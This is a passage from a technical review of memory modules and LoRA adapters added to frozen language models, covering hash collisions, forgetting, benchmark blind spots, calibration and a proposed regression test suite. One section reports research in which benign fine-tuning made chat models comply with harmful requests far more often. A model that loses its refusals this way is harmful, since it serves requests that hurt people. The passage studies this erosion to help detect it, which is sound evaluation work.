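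2. The adapter checks whether training ever used those rows. Training puts a permanent mark on every row it uses, and a sequence counts only if all four of its rows have the mark. Otherwise the adapter replaces the four vectors with zeros.
3. A trained matrix combines the vectors that remain into one vector, $\text{mem}$, as long as the model's hidden state $u$.
4. A learned gate $g$, between 0 and 1, scales the result, and the adapter adds it to the hidden state:

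$$u_{\text{new}} = u + 0.2\,g\,\text{mem}.$$

This happens at four of the 36 layers in Qwen3-4B. Before training, no row has a mark, so the adapter changes nothing.

### One lookup by hand

Every token has a number in the model's vocabulary. For a sequence of two tokens with numbers $a$ and $b$, the published formula gives

$$\text{row}_h = (1{,}000{,}100\,a + 1{,}000{,}003\,b + 20{,}000 + 97h) \bmod 90{,}007,$$

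where $h$ is 0, 1, 2 or 3 for the four tables, and "mod" means the remainder after division.

Suppose the news articles used in training contain "interest rates", whose two tokens have the made-up numbers 403 and 5. For the first table, the sum is $403{,}040{,}300 + 5{,}000{,}015 + 20{,}000 = 408{,}060{,}315$, which leaves a remainder of 58,584, so training marks that row in the first table and the corresponding rows in the other three. The table shows what happens when two medical phrases, also with made-up numbers, appear later.

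| Phrase | Token numbers | Rows in the four tables | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "interest rates" (in training) | 403, 5 | 58,584; 58,681; 58,778; 58,875 | Marks the rows |
| "blood pressure" (not in training) | 7, 4 | 39,858; 39,955; 40,052; 40,149 | No marks, so no effect |
| "kidney stones" (not in training) | 70, 441 | 58,584; 58,681; 58,778; 58,875 | Four marks, a false activation |

The phrase "kidney stones" retrieves what the adapter learned about interest rates. Such collisions are unavoidable because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion pairs, which must share the 90,007 rows in each table.

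The four tables are meant to make collisions rare, but with the published formula they prevent collisions no better than one table would. The four row numbers differ only by multiples of 97, so two sequences that share a row in the first table share a row in all of them. If 10,000 training sequences fill about 11% of the rows, a new sequence has about an 11% chance of landing on a marked row in all four tables. If each table scrambled the sequences differently, that probability would be about $0.11^4$, or 0.015%.

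Hou and Wang found more false activations than the calculation predicts. They attribute the excess to the uneven statistics of language and to the fact that all four hashes start from the same token numbers. If their program follows the printed formula, the main cause is that the tables share multipliers, and giving each table its own would remove most of these collisions without adding any weights.

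Collisions can make a memory nearly useless even when it is trained with the model. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes tables of about 1.7 million rows, used for 805 billion tokens of training text. Common and rare sequences shared rows, and the resulting noise pushed the gate towards closing. Removing the memory barely affected performance, so the developers released the models without it.

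### Gains and retention on Qwen3-4B

Hou and Wang trained a news adapter and a medical adapter on the same 1,000 examples each as the rank-32 LoRAs described earlier. Scores in the table are averages over three seeds. They are percentages except for translation, which uses BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

| Test | Frozen model | News adapter | News LoRA | Medical adapter | Medical LoRA |
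|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 85.14 | 87.93 | 90.15 | 86.31 | 86.13 |
| Medical questions | 53.65 | 53.57 | 54.90 | 55.79 | 57.10 |
| School science | 88.99 | 89.45 | 88.11 | 88.48 | 88.14 |
| Translation | 29.85 | 29.68 | 29.55 | 29.89 | 30.17 |
| Programming | 66.80 | 65.27 | 64.93 | 66.37 | 65.13 |
| Average retention on the other four tests | | 99.38 | 99.38 | 100.07 | 99.69 |

The adapters achieved 56% of the LoRA's gain in news and 62% in medicine, but their retention was only slightly better. The news adapter and the news LoRA both had 99.38% retention, and the medical adapter's retention was 0.38 points higher than the medical LoRA's.

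The adapter's results were more stable than those of a rank-64 LoRA. One of the three rank-64 news LoRAs cut the programming score from 66.80% to 39.40%, while the adapter retained 97.0% to 98.5% of the original score with every seed. The adapter also avoided the loss on legal questions that the LoRAs caused in Qwen3-8B. However, it has about 154 million trainable weights, compared with 66 million for the rank-32 LoRA, and it slowed text generation on programming problems by about 22%.

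One likely reason for the smaller gain is that the keys are exact token sequences. In *Writability and the Pathway*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) attached new tables of this kind to a frozen GPT-2 and trained them on 50 sentences about invented subjects. Changing only the rows that the sentences use was enough for the model to complete all 50, but the right words appeared in only 5.3% of its replies to questions about the same facts. Also training the shared matrices that read the rows raised this to 28.7%, but changed the model's predictions on unrelated text more. A penalty on such changes reduced them, but also lowered the figure to 22.0%.

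### How often the memory is triggered

The news adapter triggered at least one of its three lookups at 28% of token positions in medical questions, and the medical adapter did so at 26% of positions in news. Some of these activations come from hash collisions. Others come from ordinary phrases that occur in both kinds of text, and no hash function can prevent those.

Hou and Wang describe these as the two pairings with the highest activation, but their activation profile contains higher figures. On programming prompts, the two-token lookup alone was triggered at 39.7% of positions for the news adapter and 34.7% for the medical one. The detailed measurements of the leak therefore leave out the worst case. The news adapter also had its lowest retention, 97.7%, on programming, although the loss is only seven or eight problems out of 500.

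In the adapters' own fields, the two-token lookup triggered at 50% of positions in news and 72% in medical questions. It is therefore hard to tell a text's subject from a single position, but much easier from a whole prompt. Hou and Wang scored each prompt by the share of positions that triggered the news adapter, and set a threshold that let through about 95% of news prompts. Only 0.60% of medical questions, 0.17% of science questions and 0.27% of legal questions passed it. Comparing embeddings, much as GAG's router does, lowered these rates to 0.00%, 0.00% and 0.10%.

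The adapter doesn't use this whole-prompt signal. An operator could switch the memory off whenever the share falls below the threshold, which would remove nearly all of the leak on prompts like these. But the news prompts may have been unusually easy to recognise, because they all end with the same instruction to choose a category.

### What keeps the leak small

In both pairings, the adapter's change to the hidden state averaged about 0.08% of the hidden state's size, including positions where nothing was triggered. Where the memory was active, the average was just under 0.3%, and the largest 5% of changes were above 1.1%.

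The gate plays a smaller role in Hou and Wang's results than they claim when they call it the primary defence. On active positions, it averaged 0.64 in medical questions and 0.69 in news, so it let about two-thirds of the signal through. Fixing it at 1 raised the average change on medical questions from 0.275% to 0.505%, which is still small. Most of the protection must therefore come from the fixed factor of 0.2 and the small size of the retrieved vectors.

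The gate also barely responds to the surrounding text. One part of its formula compares the retrieved vector with the hidden state, which in DeepSeek's design lets the gate close when the two conflict. Removing that part left the average change almost the same, at 0.273%. The gate thus depends almost entirely on which rows are retrieved, and would treat "kidney stones" the same way as "interest rates". This may be because the adapter's gate was trained only on specialist examples, so it was never trained to close on anything else, whereas MemSFT's router was trained on general examples too.

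A test on Qwen3-8B also suggests that selectivity matters less than size. The complete adapter had an average legal score of 72.53%, against 71.91% for the frozen model. The score was 72.06% without the check for marked rows and 71.86% without the gate, so removing either protection did no noticeable harm. Similarly, the biology LoRA barely reduced general ability at 40% strength, although it was active on every token.

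### The answers that changed

The news adapter changed 3.80% of the 4,183 medical answers from right to wrong and 3.75% from wrong to right. Together these make up 7.55%, the share of questions for which Hou and Wang report a changed prediction.

The share of changed answers should be larger than the sum of the two flip rates. These are multiple-choice questions, and the model got about 1,940 of them wrong, so some answers must have moved from one wrong option to another. If the wrong answers that changed had been spread evenly over the three other options, two would have moved to another wrong option for each one corrected, and the true share of changed answers would be about 15%. In the other pairing too, the flips of 0.36% and 1.79% add up to the reported 2.16%, apart from rounding. The reported rate almost certainly counts only switches between right and wrong.

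The measured loss of 0.05 points is the right number for a regression check, though it understates how many users would see a different answer. With a flip rate of 7.55%, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.0755/4183}$, or 0.42 points. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the true loss is therefore $0.05 + 1.645 \times 0.42 = 0.75$ points. The adapter stays within a one-point margin on this test, at least for the single training run measured.

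Out of 7,600 news answers, the medical adapter corrected about 136 and turned about 27 correct ones wrong, a split far too uneven to be chance. So a change of 0.08% in the hidden state can still shift behaviour systematically, in this case for the better. Both tasks require choosing from a list, and the adapter may have taught the model to do that more reliably, which is how Hou and Wang explain a similar gain from their LoRAs.

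### Updating only a few rows

Another way to protect general ability is to let the memory act on all text but let training change only parts of the memory. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, using Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion weights. They added a table of 16,384 rows at each of three layers. At every token, the model reads the rows that best match its internal state.

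They first trained the new tables on 50,000 general assistant replies, with the original weights frozen. They then trained the tables on 60,000 medical exam questions, updating at most 512 rows per table at each step. They chose the rows that the model read much more often on the current examples than on general text, so the rows it relies on for general text should change little.

The researchers measured forgetting in two ways. TriviaQA accuracy shows whether the model can still recall facts, and perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, shows how well it still predicts ordinary prose. The table gives averages over several seeds.

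| Method | Medical accuracy (%) | TriviaQA accuracy (%) | WikiText perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 25.6 | 13.15 |
| Sparse memory, fixed strength | 36.9 | 25.2 | 12.72 |
| Sparse memory, trainable strength | 37.8 | 22.3 | 13.14 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 19.3 | 15.47 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 16.3 | 18.91 |

LoRA and full fine-tuning did worse on both measures. LoRA lost 6.3 points on TriviaQA and raised perplexity by 18%, while full fine-tuning lost 9.3 points and raised perplexity by 44%. The sparse memory with fixed strength lost 0.4 points on TriviaQA and slightly improved perplexity, but it gained only 2.5 points in medicine, compared with 4.6 for LoRA.

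In the version with trainable strength, training could also adjust how strongly the memory acts. Perplexity stayed at the original level, but the model lost 3.3 points on TriviaQA. An operator who checked only perplexity would have missed this drop. Most tokens in an article are easy to predict from grammar and context, so a model can forget many facts before its perplexity rises noticeably.

Gupta and colleagues call the study a work in progress. The memory was first trained on general text and the LoRA was not, and they did not separate the effect of this extra training from that of sparse updates. They used only 1,000 TriviaQA questions, too few to rule out a real drop of about two points for the fixed-strength version. Some of the LoRA's drop on TriviaQA could also come from shorter replies, because the scoring checks whether a reply contains the answer, which favours long replies, and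 a model trained on exam options may write shorter ones.

### A base model that needs its modules

In *Knowledge Offloading*, Galliamov, Choenni and Titov (2026) removed about 12% of a model's weights, left the rest unchanged, and trained add-on modules to replace what was lost. Each module covers one subject, such as history or geography, and combines a LoRA with trained vectors that the attention heads can read. A small classifier picks one module for each input.

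On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Llama-3.2-3B scored 56.0% intact, 24.9% after the removal and 52.0% with its modules attached. The larger Llama-3.1-8B fell from 66.7% to 40.8% and recovered to 60.3%. General ability therefore declined by four to six points in both models even with modules attached, and detaching the modules does not restore the original model.

The researchers also built a version with one module per language and tried every module on every language. Perplexity was always lowest with the matching module, and a wrong module was always worse than none. On Italian text, for example, perplexity was 13.1 with the Italian module, 18.7 with no module, and between 19.5 and 23.3 with the others. This system has no inactive setting, so a routing mistake gives higher perplexity than the reduced model would alone.

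### Signals the frozen model cannot use

In *TokenMem*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give retrieved text its own attention step at every layer, so that it doesn't compete with the question for attention. The added weights learn to follow the text even when it contradicts the model's existing knowledge. On questions with deliberately false passages, Qwen3-4B with TokenMem followed the passage 69% to 70% of the time, compared with 20% to 52% when the passage was in the prompt.

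On ordinary questions with correct passages, TokenMem scored 0.8 to 30.8 points below plain retrieval across all five models and all three datasets. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B answered 68.8% of medical questions correctly with no added knowledge, 85.5% with the passage in its prompt and only 54.7% with TokenMem. The added weights were trained on news questions and on false passages about science and medicine, and Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to unfamiliar medical terms. Putting the passage in the prompt helped the same model on the same questions, so the drop must have come from how TokenMem added the knowledge.

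An earlier system shows more directly how such injections fail. Wind (2026) tried to make a frozen Qwen3-4B state stored facts, and *Prometheus Mind* reports four attempts that did not work:

- Adding the averaged vectors of a fact's words to the hidden states had no effect.
- A trained network that converted facts into hidden states had no effect on the output either.
- Replacing the hidden state near the last layer made the model write "Mark Mark Mark Mark".
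- Training the whole injection mechanism at once gave 100% accuracy on the training facts and 0% on new ones.

Wind concludes that a frozen model can process only the kinds of hidden states it met in training, and that it ignores other signals or becomes unstable. The version that worked injected the vector the model uses to score the answer word, scaled to the size of the hidden state. It did this only for the first word of the reply, because repeating the injection brought the loops back. This version got seven items right on a test of new facts that had only eight.

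Jumle (2026) studied the problem more thoroughly in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, with two Qwen3.5 models. The system records how a statement such as "My dog's name is Pepper" changes the hidden states in the last layers, and adds that change back in a later conversation if the subject is similar enough. The similarity threshold is set so that only about 5% of 100 generic prompts would pass.

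This gate kept the memory almost completely inactive on other subjects. About 98% of replies to 50 unrelated prompts were identical, token for token, to those of the model without a memory. When the gate was forced open, only 6% to 10% were identical. Identical replies are much stronger evidence of inactivity than equal scores, because scores can stay equal when some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

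But the stored facts were nearly useless. At most 15% of replies used the fact correctly, compared with 96% to 98% when the fact was in the prompt. At higher strength, the answer to "What's my dog's name?" became "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". Jumle explains that a model reading a fact in its prompt works out what the fact implies for each question. A stored change is one fixed average that pushes every token in the same direction, so it can make the model say "Pepper" but can't limit the word to where it belongs.

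## What damage do closed-book benchmarks miss?

Closed-book benchmarks test recall of facts, so they miss the far greater harm that specialist add-ons often do to other abilities. When Wang and colleagues attached a biology LoRA to Qwen3-14B, the model's score fell by 1.4 points on a test of academic knowledge and by 41.7 points on a test of following instructions.

### Five tests, different verdicts

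Wang and colleagues' general average combines five tests: MATH-500 (maths problems), IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a required format), MMLU-Redux (academic knowledge), C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) and INCLUDE (regional knowledge in many languages).

The table shows how many points Qwen3-14B's score changed on each test. In the last row, the model's own weights stay frozen, and the biology memory supplies half of every prediction.

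| System | MATH-500 | IFEval | MMLU-Redux | C-Eval | INCLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, full fine-tuning | −65.3 | −66.8 | −17.3 | −3.4 | −4.2 |
| Biology, LoRA | −0.4 | −41.7 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −3.2 |
| Geoscience, full fine-tuning | −38.7 | −41.1 | −44.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Geoscience, LoRA | −31.0 | −4.0 | −7.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Law, full fine-tuning | −29.0 | −15.6 | −7.0 | −1.5 | +1.7 |
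| Law, LoRA | −44.6 | −15.2 | −8.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Biology, fixed blend ($\lambda = 0.5$) | −46.8 | −62.3 | −28.8 | −1.2 | −1.1 |

An operator who used only C-Eval and INCLUDE, and allowed a loss of up to five points on each, would approve all seven systems, even though each lost at least 29 points in maths or instruction following.

No single test would have caught all the damage. The biology LoRA left maths almost intact, while the law LoRA cut the maths score from 96.4% to 51.8%. The most sensitive test also depends on the base model. A biology LoRA lowered LLaMA2-13B's C-Eval score by 13.2 points to 25.3%, about the score expected from guessing among four options. It lowered the MATH-500 score by only one point, because the bare model solved just 7.1% of the problems and its score could not fall much.

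In the geoscience rows, full fine-tuning lowered the MMLU-Redux score by 44.2 points and the INCLUDE score by only 0.6, although both are multiple-choice tests of knowledge. For INCLUDE, Wang and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to the listed options, without having it write anything. For MMLU-Redux, the model had to reason in writing before answering, with randomly sampled tokens. The fine-tuned model may still have known many of the MMLU-Redux answers but failed to reach them in writing. C-Eval complicates this explanation, because its score fell by only 0.7 points. Wang and colleagues list it among the tests with written reasoning, but without sampling.

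### Averages hide opposite movements

The measured damage depends on the test, even among closed-book quizzes. In the check by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's FreebaseQA score rose with LoRA from 61.06% to 62.03%, a gain of 11 answers that could easily be chance. Its WebQuestions score fell from 49.96% to 39.47%, a loss of 119 answers. Prompt tuning lowered the scores by 0.4 points on FreebaseQA and 12.7 on WebQuestions, much like BLADE.

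FreebaseQA and WebQuestions both take their answers from Freebase, so the source of the facts can't explain the gap between their losses. The wording of the questions or the form of the expected answers might. An operator who tested only on FreebaseQA and TriviaQA would have found that LoRA lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points, compared with 8.6 points on WebQuestions and Natural Questions.

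Broader averages can also hide damage. When Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, the settings they selected lowered the average of nine general categories by 1.4 points, within their two-point limit for forgetting. Instruction following fell by 9.0 points, but a 5.8-point gain in programming offset much of that in the average. Under the same limit, one category could fall by 18 points if the other eight stayed the same.

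A LoRA strength of 60% looked like the best compromise for biology, but it is worth reconsidering because the model lost 3.0 points on IFEval, compared with an average loss of 1.07. At 80% strength, the model lost 21.9 points on IFEval and no more than 2.0 on any other test.

Mixing general examples into the training data reduced the damage to instruction following but increased the damage to math. The mixed version scored 26.6 points higher than the ordinary biology LoRA on IFEval but 4.7 points lower on MATH-500.

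### Skills that arrive late in training

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue ordinary text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and solves problems.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, compared how much each ability improves in post-training with how much it drops when further fine-tuning adds new knowledge. They trained four assistants on invented news articles or biomedical documents and tested seven general abilities. Abilities that had improved more in post-training tended to drop more, with a correlation of about 0.9. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B lost nearly 15 points in instruction following and more than 25 in maths. Scores on graduate-level science questions, broad academic knowledge and two reasoning tests, which post-training had barely improved,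 hardly fell.

If models acquire most of their facts in pretraining, a closed-book quiz tests the part of the model that is harder to damage. However, Padmanabhan and colleagues mostly describe full fine-tuning. They found that LoRA often reduced forgetting, but models learned less of the new material.

Joshi and colleagues found that, at their highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests where the model writes a free reply and by 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. They suggest testing the same ability in both forms, which would help distinguish lost knowledge from trouble expressing it. A closed-book quiz falls between the two forms because the model writes its answer but needs only a few words.

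Fine-tuning on US bar exam questions gave the starkest example of damage that a closed-book benchmark missed. The selected model lost only 0.2 points on MMLU, the academic knowledge test, but 22.9 on instruction following, 19.4 on maths and 14.7 on programming. These models were fully fine-tuned, so the sizes of the losses do not carry over to a frozen model with an add-on, but the biology LoRA shows that the pattern can.

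### Refusing harmful requests

Assistants also learn during post-training to refuse harmful requests, and training on a small amount of harmless data can undo this. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained 138 versions of eight chat models on five ordinary datasets. For 120 of these versions, they froze the base model and trained a rank-16 LoRA on 1,600 examples. They sent each version 288 harmful requests and had another model judge the replies.

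Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the requests before training and 34% to 59% after LoRA training on general or programming instructions.

Specialist question sets did much less harm. None of the 24 LoRAs trained on MedQA, the medical exam questions, crossed the ten-point line. Training on maths word problems pushed only one model, OLMo-2-13B, across it. Specialist data that look like exam questions may therefore carry less risk than data that look like an assistant's replies.

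The evidence on medical data is mixed, however. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that an ordinary LoRA trained on MedQA substantially weakened refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Cao and colleagues tested. The two studies used partly different harmful requests, and differences in training could also have affected the results. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from and found that three families (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) were less safe and one, UltraMedical, was consistently safer. The effect of medical training on safety evidently varies, so each add-on needs its own safety test.

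Random variation in training adds to the uncertainty. Three LoRAs trained identically except for the random seed typically differed by 5 points in harmful compliance, and by 26 in the worst case.

A knowledge test would probably not reveal any of this. Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to each original model's internal vectors to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the trained versions. At the last token of the request, it separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 trained versions. At the last token before the reply, the vectors for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones, and further in the versions that complied more. So the trained models still represented harmful requests as harmful but had become less likely to refuse them.

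Neither Li and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested refusals, so their results don't show how GAG or MemSFT affects them.

### Languages, mixed tasks and conversations

The six closed-book sets that Li and colleagues used are in English, so they can't show whether a model still replies in the user's language. The nutrition models in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* were trained on English meal descriptions. Before training, they answered non-English queries in the query's language 77.3% of the time, and afterwards they did so 1.9% of the time. When the frozen original models had the trained copy's answer in their prompts, they did so 73.7% of the time.

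Such queries need both specialist and general ability in the same reply, as do specialist problems with a required format. MathIF combines maths problems with instructions such as using only lowercase letters. A fine-tuned model solved one polynomial problem but broke the lowercase rule by writing a capital R. The table shows the average results for eight pairs of models.

| MathIF | Original model | Fine-tuned copy | Original with the copy's answer |
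|---|---|---|---|
| Correct maths (%) | 40.6 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| All format demands met (%) | 50.1 | 21.3 | 45.8 |

The user wants to know how often a reply is both correct and in the right form, which even these two rows don't show. For the fine-tuned copy, the share can't exceed 21.3%. For the original with the copy's answer, it could be anywhere from 9.8% to 45.8%, depending on how often the same reply passes both tests. A check on mixed tasks should therefore count the replies that pass both.

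Closed-book benchmarks also miss damage to conversation. OCR-Nemotron-1.1-14B, a model fine-tuned for coding, scored 73.4 points below the original model on CoQA, a set of linked questions about a passage. The frozen original stayed within 0.8 points of its unaided score when its prompt included the fine-tuned model's answer. But each CoQA conversation is about one short text, so the benchmark doesn't test changes of subject. A router that reads earlier messages could go wrong when, for example, a user talks about vaccines for an hour and then asks for help with a letter.

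### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. An add-on can change a model's confidence without changing its answers. Suppose a frozen model gives the right token a probability of 90% and a specialist model gives it 40%. A blend that gives the specialist a weight of $\lambda = 0.3$ lowers the token's probability to 75%. The token is still the most likely, so an accuracy test shows no change.

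The difference matters to an operator who sends uncertain answers to a human. If an add-on raises the model's average confidence from 80% to 95% while its accuracy stays at 80%, fewer wrong answers will reach the human. The usual measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\,\big|,$$

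where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ answers. Researchers who already run a closed-book check need only save the probabilities, but neither Li and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report the result.

### What the broader suites cover

The suites in recent studies overlap less than their size suggests.

| Ability | Li and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Joshi and colleagues | Padmanabhan and colleagues |
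|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Six closed-book sets | MMLU-Redux, C-Eval, INCLUDE | MMLU, TruthfulQA | GPQA, MMLU-Pro |
| Instruction following | None | IFEval | IFEval | IFEval |
| Maths | None | MATH-500 | MATH | MATH-Hard |
| Other reasoning | HotpotQA, in part | None | HellaSwag, WinoGrande | BBH, MuSR |
| Programming | None | None | MBPP and HumanEval | HumanEval |
| Languages other than English | None | C-Eval, INCLUDE | None | None |
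| Refusals | None | None | WildJailbreak, WildGuardTest | None |
| Calibration | None | None | None | None |
| Long conversations | None | None | None | None |

Joshi and colleagues use the broadest suite and the only one with safety tests. Two of its nine categories measure refusals, one for plainly harmful requests and one for requests that disguise the harm. Bar exam training lowered these scores by 12.0 and 10.9 points, respectively. The tests range from 541 prompts for IFEval to 14,042 questions for MMLU, so instruction following, the ability that suffers most often, has one of the smallest tests.

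Running all nine categories for every candidate add-on takes a lot of compute. Joshi and colleagues tried each of the 84 possible sets of three categories on their chemistry task, and 23 of them led to the same choice of training settings as the full suite. They picked one of the 23 (MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest), and it also led to the same choices as the full suite on the other two tasks. This works because losses in most categories rise and fall together. The result supports using a small suite to choose between settings, but it doesn't show that three tests can measure the damage or catch a loss in a category they leave out.

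### Measures without an answer key

Every test so far needs someone to define a good reply. A researcher can instead compare the two systems' predictions directly, on any prompt, including a request for a letter that has no single right answer. The bare model first writes a reply. Both systems then read it, and at each token the researcher computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions:

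$$D=\sum_{v}p_{\text{base}}(v)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{base}}(v)}{p_{\text{sys}}(v)}.$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $p_{\text{sys}}$ is the prediction of the system with its add-on. If the two agree completely, $D$ is zero. Suppose the bare model gives "Lima" 90% and "Cusco" 10%, and the system gives them 80% and 20%. Then

$$D=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.8}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2}=0.037.$$

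Exact match would miss this change if both systems still wrote "Lima".

*TMS* (2026) proves that if a test gives each reply a score between 0 and 1, the average score can change by at most the average of $\sqrt{2D}$ over the test's prompts, where $D$ is now the divergence for a whole reply. The change in score is at most twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems give to any set of replies. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$.

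The factor of two in the first step is unnecessary for scores between 0 and 1, so the limit tightens to $\sqrt{D/2}$. In the example, where the reply is a single word, the limit is then 13.5 points and the true change is 10. *TMS* measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the changed model to the base, but Pinsker's inequality holds in both directions.

The theorem is more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee. Guaranteeing a loss below one point requires $D$ to stay under 0.0002 for a whole reply, and few add-ons that teach the model anything could do that on every prompt. A large divergence also doesn't prove harm, since a system that writes "The capital is Lima" instead of "Lima" diverges sharply but is still right.

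Divergence has better support as a warning signal. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared several possible predictors of forgetting in fine-tuned models. Divergence from the base model, measured in the direction of the formula above, did best, scoring 0.96 for predictive power against 0.93 for the opposite direction. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting poorly, because some models forgot a lot after small changes. Joshi and colleagues also found that neither weight changes nor the training loss distinguished the runs that forgot badly from the others.

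*RL's Razor* measured divergence on prompts from the new task. That would mislead in a system with a router, where predictions should change on specialist prompts but not on general ones. The operator needs to measure divergence on general prompts, and it would help to report the first token of the reply separately. Cao and colleagues found the drift in refusals at the start of the reply, and averaging over a hundred tokens could hide a change in the first.

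A blended system such as MemSFT provides another signal for free, the weight $\lambda_t$ that its router gives the memory at each token. When the system samples its tokens, each one comes from the memory with probability $\lambda_t$, so the memory contributes at least one token to a reply with a probability of

$$1-\prod_t(1-\lambda_t),$$

averaged over the frozen model's replies, and the expected score can't change by more than that. For a general question about the atmosphere of Mars, the router's average weight was 0.003 on function words and 0.007 on content words. At 0.005 per token, the limit for a 100-token reply is 39%. Since MemSFT's measured losses were close to zero, the limit is very loose, but a jump in the average $\lambda_t$ on ordinary prompts would still be an early sign of trouble.

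### A design for a regression check

Covering these gaps takes several small tests instead of one large one. The counts below give a harmless add-on an 80% chance of passing each test, assuming that 8% of answers flip between right and wrong. For refusals, the assumed flip rate is 2%, because a well-behaved model rarely changes whether it refuses a harmful request. The margins are only illustrative.

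| Part of the suite | Possible source | Questions | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall and calibration | The six closed-book sets | 6,810 | 1 |
| Instruction following | IFEval | 541 | 3 |
| Instructions after a specialist conversation | IFEval prompts, placed after several turns on the specialist subject | 541 | 3 |
| Maths with written working | MATH | 1,250 | 2 |
| Programming | MBPP and HumanEval | 664 | 3 |
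| Users' other languages | Translated questions and instructions | 1,250 | 2 |
| Harmful requests | Several public sets, pooled | 1,250 | 1 |
| Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Written to match | 1,250 | 2 |
| General questions close to the specialist field | Written for the field | 1,250 | 2 |
| Specialist questions with a format or language demand | Written for the field | 550 | 3, on the demand |

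The harmless requests matter because a model that refused everything would pass the test above them. For a hospital's immunology add-on, the questions close to the field would cover everyday vaccines and common illnesses.

The operator runs the whole suite four times, for about 61,000 replies:

1. The bare model answers every question.
2. The bare model answers again, which shows how many answers flip through sampling alone.
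3. The complete system answers as users would meet it, with its router, search and prompt templates in place.
4. The system answers with the router forced on, so that the specialist knowledge reaches every question.

The last run measures the harm per false activation, which the published results for GAG don't include. For MemSFT, which has no simple on-off switch, fixing $\lambda$ at the values its router uses on specialist text would serve the same purpose. An always-on LoRA doesn't need this run because it is already active on every input.

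The operator should report the false-activation rate for each part of the suite beside its accuracy figure. Suppose 60% of a hospital assistant's general questions are unrelated to health, 20% ask for help with writing or code, and 20% concern everyday health. The router misfires on 0.3%, 2% and 30% of them, respectively, and the forced run shows losses of 5, 40 and 8 points. Multiplying each rate by its loss gives expected losses of 0.015, 0.8 and 2.4 points. Weighted by each group's share of questions, the overall loss is 0.65 points, which would pass a one-point margin even though the loss on everyday health questions is more than twice that margin.

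An operator who trains many candidate add-ons can use three or four of the tests to choose between them, then run the full suite only on the selected one. That run has to use the exact add-on that users will get. Because refusals varied so much between random seeds, a pass for one training run is weak evidence that the next would pass, even with the same data and settings.
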